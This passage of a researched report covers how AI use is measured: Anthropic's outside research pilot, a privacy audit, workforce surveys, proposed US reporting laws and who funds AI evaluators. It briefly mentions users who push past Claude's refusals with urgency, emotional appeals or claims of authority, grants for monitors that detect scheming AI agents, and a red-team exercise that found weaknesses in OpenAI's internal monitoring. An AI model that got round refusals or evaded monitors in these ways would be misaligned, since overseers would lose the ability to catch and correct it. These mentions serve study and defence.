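Shao and colleagues then compared the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations each. Claude taught about equally often everywhere, but users in countries whose governments were better prepared for AI tried to understand its answers more often (a correlation of 0.54, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). However, 19 countries is a small sample, and Claude's users in a poorer country may be a very different part of the population from its users in a richer one, so it is too early to conclude that people in less prepared countries learn less from AI.

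Friction, defined broadly as anything that slows a user down, even a request for clarification, occurred in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of the conversations with friction, the user's request was unclear and Claude then misunderstood it. Claude was the source in 39% and the user in 19%. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, Claude classified the outcome as productive 81.5% of the time, meaning only that the transcript seemed to show clarification, refinement or learning. Nobody measured the results, although Anthropic says in its announcement that working through friction improves them.

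#### The checks on Claude's labels

Before the main run, the Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared its labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The labels initially matched 56% of the time. The team rewrote the instructions until the labels matched on every conversation, but it used the same ten conversations throughout, so the result doesn't show that the model would do as well on others. Even ten new conversations would have been a weak test, because a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting all ten right (0.75¹⁰).

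The team also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether Claude used the full range of labels. They measured the spread with normalised entropy:

H_norm = H / log K

H is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly the conversations are divided among them, and K is the number of labels. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The facet for a task's stakes scored 0.75, so Claude distinguished between conversations. But random labels would score close to 1, so this check cannot show that the labels were correct.

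Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels against the Claude conversations. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the large contrasts they report, such as the one between presentations and medical guidance, but could explain a difference of a few percentage points.

### Oxford: how people feel

The Oxford team is studying how people feel while using Claude and how those feelings relate to what Claude does. The results are preliminary, and the team was still writing them up when Anthropic announced them.

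People were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and they pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed. They were more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric, and seemed satisfied when it simply helped. The team also found that states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment go together in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing. The similarity is in how feelings combine, such as whether absorbed people also enjoy themselves, and does not mean that people enjoy Claude as much as the rest of the web.

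Warm replies from Claude may cheer people up, but people who are already cheerful may also draw warmer replies. Claude also labels both sides of the same conversation, so a generally pleasant impression could lead it to describe itself as warm and the user as positive. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly giving people warmer or cooler versions of Claude and asking them how they feel. OpenAI and MIT similarly assigned people to different voices at random in their trial on loneliness.

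### METR: how much time Claude saves

METR turned to conversation data partly because experiments with programmers were becoming harder to run. In its first experiment, using data from February to June 2025, experienced developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported that a second experiment, which began in August 2025, had become unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understated AI's effect.

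Studying conversations avoids this difficulty because nobody has to give up AI. In a separate study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) used a measure that Anthropic had introduced in its work on productivity:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI

If a programmer spends two hours with AI on a job that a language model estimates would have taken six hours without it, the time-savings factor is three. METR's staff had factors from about 1.5 to 13, which METR treated as a soft upper limit on their real gain in productivity. The real gain can be lower because people don't use AI for everything. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, a gain of 2.5 times. People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff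 member, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time.

In the pilot, METR asked whether newer Claude models save more time than older ones. Its early results suggest that they do, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figure. The analysis depends on Claude's estimates of how long people would have needed without AI. To check these estimates, METR had Claude estimate times for tasks from an earlier study of developers, and the results correlated with the known completion times.

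A correlation shows that Claude generally gives longer estimates for longer tasks, but those estimates could still be far too high. Suppose three tasks took one, two and four hours, and Claude estimated two, four and eight. The correlation would be perfect, but every time savings factor would be twice what it should be. This worry is realistic because, in METR's study of its own staff, an OpenAI model's estimates were usually higher than the 34 human estimates METR compared them with.

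The error matters less for comparing two models. If the real factors are 2 for the old model and 3 for the new one, an error that doubles both gives 4 and 6, and the new model's factor is still 1.5 times the old one's. The comparison fails if people give the new model different kinds of work and Claude overestimates that work by more. METR therefore has a better chance of showing that time savings are growing than of showing how large they are.

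METR had not finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the pilot's results. As of 22 November 2026, no write-up appeared in METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, although METR publishes its main findings separately.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described people breaking its rules, and withheld only those that described how people got round its safeguards. It told the team why whenever it changed or removed a cluster. The percentages below cover the open-ended clusters that Anthropic's staff reviewed.

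| Team | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% | Full paper, November 2026 |
| Oxford | 3.33%, not counting the facet removed entirely | 3.85% | Preliminary |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% | Preliminary |

These shares are too small to change Stanford's main findings, but they could matter for a study of misuse because the missing clusters all concern the same kind of behaviour. Judging by the two percentages, the affected clusters in Stanford's data were also more than twice the average size.

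Anthropic did not remove every reference to evasion. One cluster in the Stanford paper describes people who use urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority to push past Claude's refusals. Publishing this seems reasonable because readers learn that it happens but don't get a method they could copy.

### The privacy audit

Even when conversations are grouped, a very specific group may identify a particular person. Before publishing the data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it.

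Anthropic first wrote a threat model, a document that sets out what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. It borrowed the UK data protection regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic assumed the intruder would also have the best available AI models and know exactly how the tool works, but would not have access to Anthropic's computers.

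The threat model lists four harms. An attacker might show that a named person discussed bankruptcy with Claude, infer that someone has a serious illness, learn something sensitive about the members of a small local congregation, or discover a company's unannounced product. Learning that some Claude users are looking for jobs doesn't count, because that could describe millions of people. A finding that only embarrasses Anthropic doesn't count either, because a company could otherwise cite privacy to hide bad news.

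The Imperial team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It identified no users and found no violations of the threat model. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Many unrelated people use the project, so the link exposed no one. Anthropic still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases, and try the Imperial team's method on future data.

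#### Recovering a hidden number

Anthropic also describes a weakness in the way the tool hides small groups. Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations, and a facet sorts them by whether the user's frustration was low, medium or high. The published table gives 70% for low and 29% for medium, and leaves out high because the number is too small. Anyone can recover it:

100 − 70 − 29 = 1

The reader now knows that one person was highly frustrated, but not who. Anthropic therefore counts this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes in the threat model. That is reasonable for frustration in a cluster about spreadsheets, but it would be less reassuring if the cluster described a dispute in one small town and the hidden answer concerned a crime. Statistical agencies often hide a second number so that readers can't work out the first by subtraction, and Anthropic could do the same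 with little loss to researchers.

The audit is good evidence that a capable outsider cannot easily identify people from this release. It is weaker evidence about the future, because anyone can keep a copy of the data and try again with better models. Anthropic also wrote the threat model, so "no violation" means the data met Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic published that standard, so critics can argue that it should be stricter.

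### How independent the studies were

The agreements let the teams publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Stanford's warning about weaker oversight of high-stakes work suggests that the teams did have this freedom, though the warning is mild and applies to AI chatbots in general.

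The right to protect confidential information could become a serious restriction if Anthropic used it broadly. When METR did separate work inside the company, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Nothing in the published accounts of the pilot suggests that Anthropic did anything similar there. Statistics about how the public uses Claude are also less sensitive than evidence about how Anthropic builds it.

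Anthropic's choice of partners is a better reason for caution. It picked groups with expertise it lacked, but also groups it already knew and trusted to handle the problems of a pilot. This was a practical way to start, but the teams, like other evaluators, depend on the lab's goodwill for access, and the three did not include its harshest critics. Anthropic could reduce the problem in later rounds by letting an outside panel choose the proposals.

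The sample also left out everyone who uses Claude through a Team or Enterprise account or the API. Much professional use probably happens there, because companies often forbid staff to put confidential work into personal accounts. Stanford's figures on consequential work therefore describe people with consumer accounts, and the share of such work could well be higher among employees using company accounts.

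None of the researchers could read Claude conversations, a restriction that also applies to Anthropic's staff when they use the tool for research. The three teams therefore chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but relied on Anthropic's model for every judgement about the conversations themselves. If Claude tends to describe its own behaviour too kindly or too harshly, the results of all three studies will reflect that bias.

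Anthropic can check some of Claude's labels without exposing conversations. For its own study of Claude Code, which resembled METR's proposal, it compared the labels with automatic records of each session. The records showed changes to code in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier had labelled as creating or modifying code. Automatic records can't show whether a user learned something or felt better, so for those questions Anthropic would need volunteers who agree to let outside researchers read their conversations and interview them afterwards.

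Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive by its own standards and has not decided how many more studies it can support. It has invited other researchers to describe what they would like to study.

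## Surveys, official statistics and reporting laws

The three outside teams chose their own questions about Claude's users but could not ask the users directly. Survey researchers can, and they can also reach people who don't appear in usage logs, such as a nurse who has never opened a chatbot. If an accountant uses Claude at home and her employer's ChatGPT account at work, each company sees only part of her use. Neither reliably knows her occupation, how big her firm is or whether it has stopped hiring. A questionnaire can cover all of this in a few minutes.

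Survey answers depend on what people remember and what they think counts as AI. Someone whose accounting software uses a language model may say they don't use AI, because they don't know it's there. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### One question, two wordings

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked firms about AI since 2023 and publishes results every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in the production of goods and services". The bureau then changed the wording to "in any business function", and the share of firms reporting that they used AI jumped from 10% to 17%. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay by Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, attributes the jump to the new wording.

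For example, a restaurant owner who writes job adverts with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered no to the old question, because AI has no part in making the meals. The same owner could answer yes to the new question without having changed how the restaurant uses AI.

Joining the two series therefore exaggerates growth. Measured use was about 4% in late 2023 and 10% in September 2025 under the old question, and 17% in November 2025 and 18% in February 2026 under the new one. A large part of the apparent rise from 4% to 18% came from the change of question. Statistical agencies can connect such series by asking both versions for a while.

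Other sources differ even more. Ramp, which manages business expenses, counts customers that pay for AI services. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives and counted robotics and self-driving vehicles as AI-related technologies. Goldschlag compares the results, which range from 9% to 78% of firms for 2025 alone.

| Source | What counts as using AI | Share of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Use in producing goods and services | 10% (September 2025) |
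| Census Bureau, new question | Use in any business function | 17% (November 2025) |
| Ramp | Paying for AI services | 48% of its customers (February 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Generating text with language models | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any AI-related technology | 78% |

The Census Bureau's figure is probably the best guide to American firms in general, because the bureau draws its sample from a list of all employers outside farming. But only 10% to 15% of the firms it contacts respond. Ramp's customers chose a financial technology company, so they may be unusually keen on new software.

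A share of firms is also very different from a share of workers. Suppose a town has 90 firms with five workers each and ten firms with 200 each. If all the large firms and eight of the small ones use AI, 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 83% of the town's workers. In the United States, AI use is more common in large firms than in small ones. A firm's answer may also miss staff who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

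### Wide but shallow use

Bick and colleagues, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt University and Harvard, asked workers directly through the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Nearly 14,000 workers took part in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker gave a job title and then saw the ten most important tasks for that occupation in O*NET, the database that OpenAI and Anthropic also use. Workers ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones that AI regularly helped with. The researchers could therefore calculate what share of the people who do a task use AI for it, which can't be calculated from usage logs alone because they don't include how many people do the task.

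By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. Bick and colleagues call this use widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80% of occupations, but more than half used it in only 40% of occupations. Fewer than 3% of tasks had a usage rate above 50%, and none exceeded 70%. Even computer programmers, 81% of whom used AI, differed in which parts of the job they used it for. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern among firms, most of which use AI lightly or not at all.

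People who do the same task differ widely in whether they use AI for it. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in use, while the task and the person together explain 44%. Bick and colleagues think experience is one reason, because someone who has learned to use AI for one task can more easily try it on another. Some of the difference may also come from how people fill in questionnaires, since a respondent who tends to tick many boxes will look like a heavy user.

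The overall level of use is less certain than the pattern. Goldschlag reports that Pew found 16% of workers using AI at work in 2024, about half the share Bick and colleagues found that August. Pew's figure rose to 21% in 2025, so both surveys show growth. Bick and colleagues recruit from a paid online panel, which may attract people comfortable with technology, although their figures for ChatGPT use match those of a survey that recruited by postal address. Their definition also names products such as ChatGPT, which may help people remember using them.

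Results for single occupations are especially uncertain. The survey put AI use at 61% among construction equipment operators and 49% among laundry and dry-cleaning workers. The researchers published a rate for any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With only 20, a result of 49% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

### Why chat logs and surveys disagree

Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with task statistics from the chat logs of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The ten most common activities made up 22% of AI use in the survey but between 46% and 61% in the logs. The correlation between the survey and the logs was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot. Correlations between the logs were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

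Much of the disagreement comes from how O*NET describes work. Suppose a lawyer, a professor, a manager and a book editor each ask ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph. O*NET lists editing as a separate task for book editors, but treats it as part of drafting legal documents for lawyers, doing research for professors and preparing reports for managers. A classifier that sees only the text will probably label all four requests as editing. In the survey, each person starts from a list of tasks for their own occupation, so only the book editor can tick editing.

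The real figures fit this explanation. "Edit written materials or documents" accounted for 15.1% of work use in the ChatGPT data, but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations whose O*NET list includes it. The survey and the ChatGPT data also differ most where the explanation predicts. One activity accounts for half of the total squared difference between them, and ten account for 87%.

The labels matter most when researchers convert tasks back into occupations. In the example, this conversion would credit all four requests to editors and the few other occupations with editing on their lists. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used Anthropic's occupation scores to study pay. It reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with high scores. Bick and colleagues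 consider such scores likely to be inaccurate. The wage result could still be right, but it depends on whether the right occupations are in the high-scoring group.

Another difference is that logs count conversations or messages, while the survey counts people. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task as a product:

chats about a task = amount of the task done × share of it that uses AI × chats needed each time

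Suppose people do each of two tasks 100 times. They use AI 40 times for the first, sending one message each time, and 20 times for the second, sending six messages each time. The log then contains 40 messages for the first task and 120 for the second, so the second looks three times as important even though people use AI for it half as often.

A conversation can also belong to two activities at once. *Working with AI*, the Microsoft study (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), separates what the user wants to achieve from what the AI does. When a user asks how to print a document, the user is trying to operate office equipment and the AI is teaching them to use it.

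The survey shows each worker only ten tasks, all from their official occupation, so it would miss, for example, a salesperson who has started analysing data with AI. Tasks outside the worker's occupation made up almost 17% of all work messages in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. The survey also counts a task once whether AI helps with it hourly or monthly.

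Logs are therefore better for learning what people ask AI to do, and surveys for learning which jobs it is part of. When Bick and colleagues grouped the 332 activities into 37 broader ones, the correlation between the survey and the ChatGPT data rose from 0.11 to 0.54. They suggest that labs should sort chats by basic activity, such as writing, instead of assigning them to occupational tasks. The correlation with the Copilot data rose only to 0.21, so labels cannot explain all of the disagreement between the survey and the logs. The products also have different users, and the ChatGPT and Claude data left out employers' accounts.

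### Anthropic's interviews

Labs can also question their own users. Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask 80,508 Claude users what they wanted from AI and what worried them. Interviews can reveal hopes and fears that don't come up when people use Claude for everyday tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet. Few academic teams could afford to conduct that many.

The sample's size does not make it representative, because users chose whether to take part. Suppose half of all users are enthusiasts, and 2% of them accept the invitation compared with 1% of the others. Enthusiasts will then make up 67% of the interviews, whether there are 800 or 80,000. With 80,508 people, random sampling error is at most about 0.35 percentage points, but self-selection in this example overstates the share of enthusiasts by 17 points.

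The study also left out people who don't use Claude, including anyone who tried it and gave up. Some participants may have been more polite about AI because an AI was interviewing them. The interviews are useful for identifying the kinds of hopes and worries users have, but a poor basis for estimating what share of the public holds them.

### Exposure categories and the research hub

Official employment statistics would be more useful if they showed who uses AI. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the American unemployment rate, has no regular questions about AI use. Researchers instead sort occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much AI could affect them, and compare employment in more exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (27 August 2026) brings this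 approach into official statistics.

Exposure is a prediction of AI use, and it can be badly wrong. In a study by Bick and colleagues, a widely used exposure score predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% did. Privacy rules may explain the gap. The six scores they tested explained between about 1% and 53% of the differences in use across occupations. An official category can therefore help identify jobs worth watching, but it cannot show that AI caused a change in them.

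The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on work. The plan and two bills in Congress would coordinate these studies through an AI Workforce Research Hub, which Goldschlag still described as a proposal in 2026.

Goldschlag also wants agencies to combine their records with data from AI companies. A lab would tell an agency which businesses buy its services, and the agency would match them to its own confidential records, as the Census Bureau already does with companies that hold patents. The agency could then compare hiring and departures at firms that use AI and firms that don't. It would not have to guess at AI use from workers' occupations, but a difference in hiring might only mean that growing firms are more likely to buy AI. Agencies could start without the labs by linking firms' survey answers to employment records.

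He also wants the labs to use a standard method for turning conversations into task statistics. The current statistics are easy to misread. In his own essay, he writes that work-related messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use, but those figures were the shares of messages unrelated to work.

There is no clear public evidence that a lab has yet given a statistical agency data of this kind. Goldschlag calls for more agreements but describes none in force. Agencies can download the tables that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but these don't identify the businesses that the agencies would need to match.

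### A voluntary bill and a mandatory one

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 30 April 2026. The bill would create a regular way for AI companies and their large customers to send the Department of Labor grouped statistics on what people use AI for, broken down by place, adult age range and time. The data would have to be at least 91 days old. The department would combine the submissions in a public database and report to Congress every year.

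Nobody would have to take part, and federal agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The department could seek only a court order over a knowing and wilful misrepresentation, since the bill provides for no fines.

*Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. OpenAI's Chan Park said the bill would give policymakers, teachers, workers and employers a clearer picture while protecting privacy. The bill calls for much the same kind of information as OpenAI Signals and the Anthropic Economic Index already contain, which helps explain the labs' support. Its main advantage is that the department would set common categories after public consultation, instead of each company choosing its own.

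The rule against naming companies could make the database hard to interpret. Suppose one company reports 900 million conversations, 5% of them about coding. The next year a second company joins with 100 million, 35% of them about coding. The published share rises from 5% to 8%, although nobody's behaviour has changed, and readers cannot tell why. The department could correct for this, but outsiders could not check the correction, because the bill exempts the submissions from freedom of information requests. The bill also bars companies from submitting anything their contracts with customers forbid, which could exclude much business use.

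Warner had already introduced a stricter bill with the Republican senator Josh Hawley on 5 November 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require listed companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they laid off, hired or began retraining, and how many vacancies they left unfilled, substantially because of AI. The Department of Labor would decide which private companies must also report, and would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter.

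The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies with embarrassing figures are the least likely to volunteer them. In a 2025 statement from Senator Mark Warner's office, Senator Josh Hawley said that AI was already replacing workers and that the public needed an accurate account. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on the labour market were still small and mixed in mid-2026, which is a reason to collect better data before larger effects arrive.

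The bill's weakness is the word "substantially". If a company installs a chatbot, loses its biggest customer and then dismisses 100 support staff, its managers may not know how many of those jobs AI replaced, and they could choose the answer that looks best to investors or politicians. Goldschlag expects such judgements to become less reliable the longer a firm has used AI. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to report. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026), written for employers, warns that proposals like this may conflict with a White House order calling for minimally burdensome regulation.

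The voluntary bill would collect data on AI use, mostly from the companies that sell AI, and the mandatory bill would collect data on job changes from employers, so neither could really replace the other. An agency would have to match the two sets of records to learn whether the firms that used AI most were the ones that cut jobs, and the voluntary bill would prevent this by forbidding companies to submit data about particular employers. Both bills went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

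## Who pays for the measurement

Most measurement of AI in use is voluntary, so someone has to choose to pay for it. Grant records and disclosures show four arrangements: a lab pays the evaluator, a lab provides free access or computing credits, a lab pools its money with foundations, or foundations pay alone. It is harder to find out how much labs paid than how much foundations did. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, for example, publishes what most of its large donors gave but not what labs paid.

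### A lab pays the evaluator

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of them after Epoch approached several possible funders. OpenAI owns the problems. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.

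Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before unveiling o3 in December. Fortune (2025) reports that o3 scored just over 25%, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. The public therefore learned at about the same time that o3 was far ahead and that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch did not explain until January that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions.

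By then a contractor for Epoch had complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the link. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. That only partly excuses Epoch, which was still allowed to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, is quoted in The Decoder as saying that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. Epoch was preparing 50 of the 300 problems for this test and would not give OpenAI their solutions. A model that had memorised the other 250 solutions should do noticeably worse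 on these 50.

With so few problems, the check can catch only a large difference. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 13 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.13

Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access from the outset. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page now states that OpenAI provided funding and has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists $70,000 from the foundation Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to the benchmark, and support from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, for a pilot using unsolved problems.

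FrontierMath also contained errors that disclosure could not have fixed. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 for a new version in June 2026, together 42% of the original 350. Some corrections may have been minor, but a wrong answer key causes correct solutions to be marked as failures. Epoch lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among its 2026 work with OpenAI, so the sponsor may have helped find the errors.

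Google DeepMind supported the research behind another Epoch product, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on better terms, since Epoch AI has full rights over the index. *Epoch impact report 2025* says the index combines each model's results on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used the index to estimate that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

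Google's Gemini models appear in the index, and Google researchers helped develop the method. Still, a sponsor would find it harder to skew a combination of many benchmarks than a single benchmark it owns.

Labs also pay academics. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced an Economic Research Exchange that offers each chosen project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, so a one-year project would receive $115,000. Projects also receive usage data, but not the conversations themselves. Researchers control the design and analysis, but they must share interim findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI, which checks for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is vague enough that OpenAI could use it to dispute how bad a result looks.

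### Access without a fee

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The free access it used for the Hugging Face investigation was worth $400,000, less than 1% of that sum, so METR could probably pay for such access with donors' money, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records.

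METR has also tightened its rules on gifts. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier appeal for donations that METR was open to money from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier lab.

In return for access, METR accepts limits on what its staff may say. Under its internal policy, excerpted in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff should not use non-public information to comment on labs. They may discuss specific points that public evidence supports, but should not make blanket statements about a lab. The rule protects real secrets, but it also prevents some of the outsiders who know most about a lab from saying publicly what they think of it overall.

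These conditions have not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses.

### Labs and foundations pool their money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in late 2023 they helped to set up its AI Safety Fund, which has a little over $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists the other donors as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and one individual, Jaan Tallinn.

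The AI Safety Fund has paid out two rounds of grants. The second, announced in December 2025 in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, an average of roughly $460,000 each. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio received money to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

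At first the Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund, which gave the labs less influence over the choice of projects. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body, took over. It now manages money meant partly for independent tests of its own members' products. The foundations' involvement is some protection, but the Forum did not explain in its announcement what say they have.

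A newer, larger pool is for mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation are putting together $15 million in money and resources for this work.

### Foundations pay alone

Foundations fund much of Epoch AI's work on how people use AI. Epoch's *AI adoption and use* lists polls with the company Ipsos, including one of 2,021 American adults in March 2026. Epoch names no separate sponsor for the polls, so general donations probably pay for them.

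Coefficient Giving's listed grants to Epoch since 2022 add up to $47.8 million, about 96% of all the donations for which Epoch publishes a sum. It gave $22.7 million of that in October 2026 alone. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence from those it works with, but it would be in serious trouble if the foundation stopped funding it.

Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts that grant at $36 million. She also reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Foundations might then have far more to spend on outside scrutiny, but the amount would depend on how well investors think the labs are doing.

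The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is harder to classify. Its grants legally come from a foundation, but for anyone worried about lab money they count as lab money, because the foundation gains when OpenAI does well. In May 2026 the foundation committed an initial $250 million to work on the economic future. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, lists independent measurement of AI's economic effects among the aims of this work but doesn't allocate a specific share of the money to it. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes another programme that was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Independent evaluation of models is one of that programme's several aims.

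The funders of some projects are easier to identify. The Gates Foundation paid for the later Kenyan trial, and the Siegel Family Endowment and the Omidyar Network supported the first Santa Fe meeting.

### Does lab money bias the results?

Lab funding could make the published evidence too favourable overall, even if nobody falsifies a result. A lab could choose partners it trusts and questions on which it expects to do well. The partners might then soften their reports because they want to be invited back, and the lab could withhold any results that still looked bad.

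Labs clearly choose questions. OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark shortly before it announced a large advance in mathematics. But it also put its name to a study of loneliness among its users. The ten research questions it wrote for the Economic Research Exchange include who is not benefiting from AI and whether AI concentrates market power. The gap is clearer at the AI Safety Fund, where, judging by their titles, none of the 11 latest projects studies what AI does for ordinary users such as patients or pupils. Foundations helped pay for those projects, so labs may not be solely responsible for the omission.

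The choice of partners is also a concern. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. Anthropic, which paid for the data runs in its pilot, picked research groups it already knew. Apollo and SecureBio both receive money from the AI Safety Fund and evaluate models for individual labs. Their expertise may fully explain why they were chosen, but nobody can know whether the rejected applicants would have reached harsher conclusions.

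Evidence that evaluators worry about losing access is stronger, because METR has described its own behaviour. In its report on four labs, METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. It did this to protect its working relationships. METR took no payment from the labs, so a rule against lab money would not have solved the problem.

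Epoch takes money from labs, but it was less cautious in November 2026. It tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra from its client OpenAI, on tasks from its own work and reported that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch needed no special access for this. One report proves little about evaluators in general, but this one is consistent with the idea that relying on labs for access influences evaluators more than being paid by them does.

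Withheld results are the hardest part of the argument to test, because outsiders don't know how many there are. In the FrontierMath case, the sponsor delayed the release of its own name, not of a bad score. METR's report on the four labs carried a larger risk of withheld results, because any company could leave without explanation before approving the use of its non-public information. If six labs had joined and the two with the weakest monitoring had left, the public would have read only about the other four and might have concluded that the industry was safer than it was. METR disclosed that companies could leave, so readers at least know that this could have happened.

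### The labs' reply and the safeguards

Defenders of lab funding reply that measuring frontier AI is expensive and impossible without the labs' cooperation. The cost argument was fair when Epoch was looking for a sponsor for FrontierMath, but it is weaker now that METR can raise $71 million in six months and one foundation can give Epoch $22.7 million.

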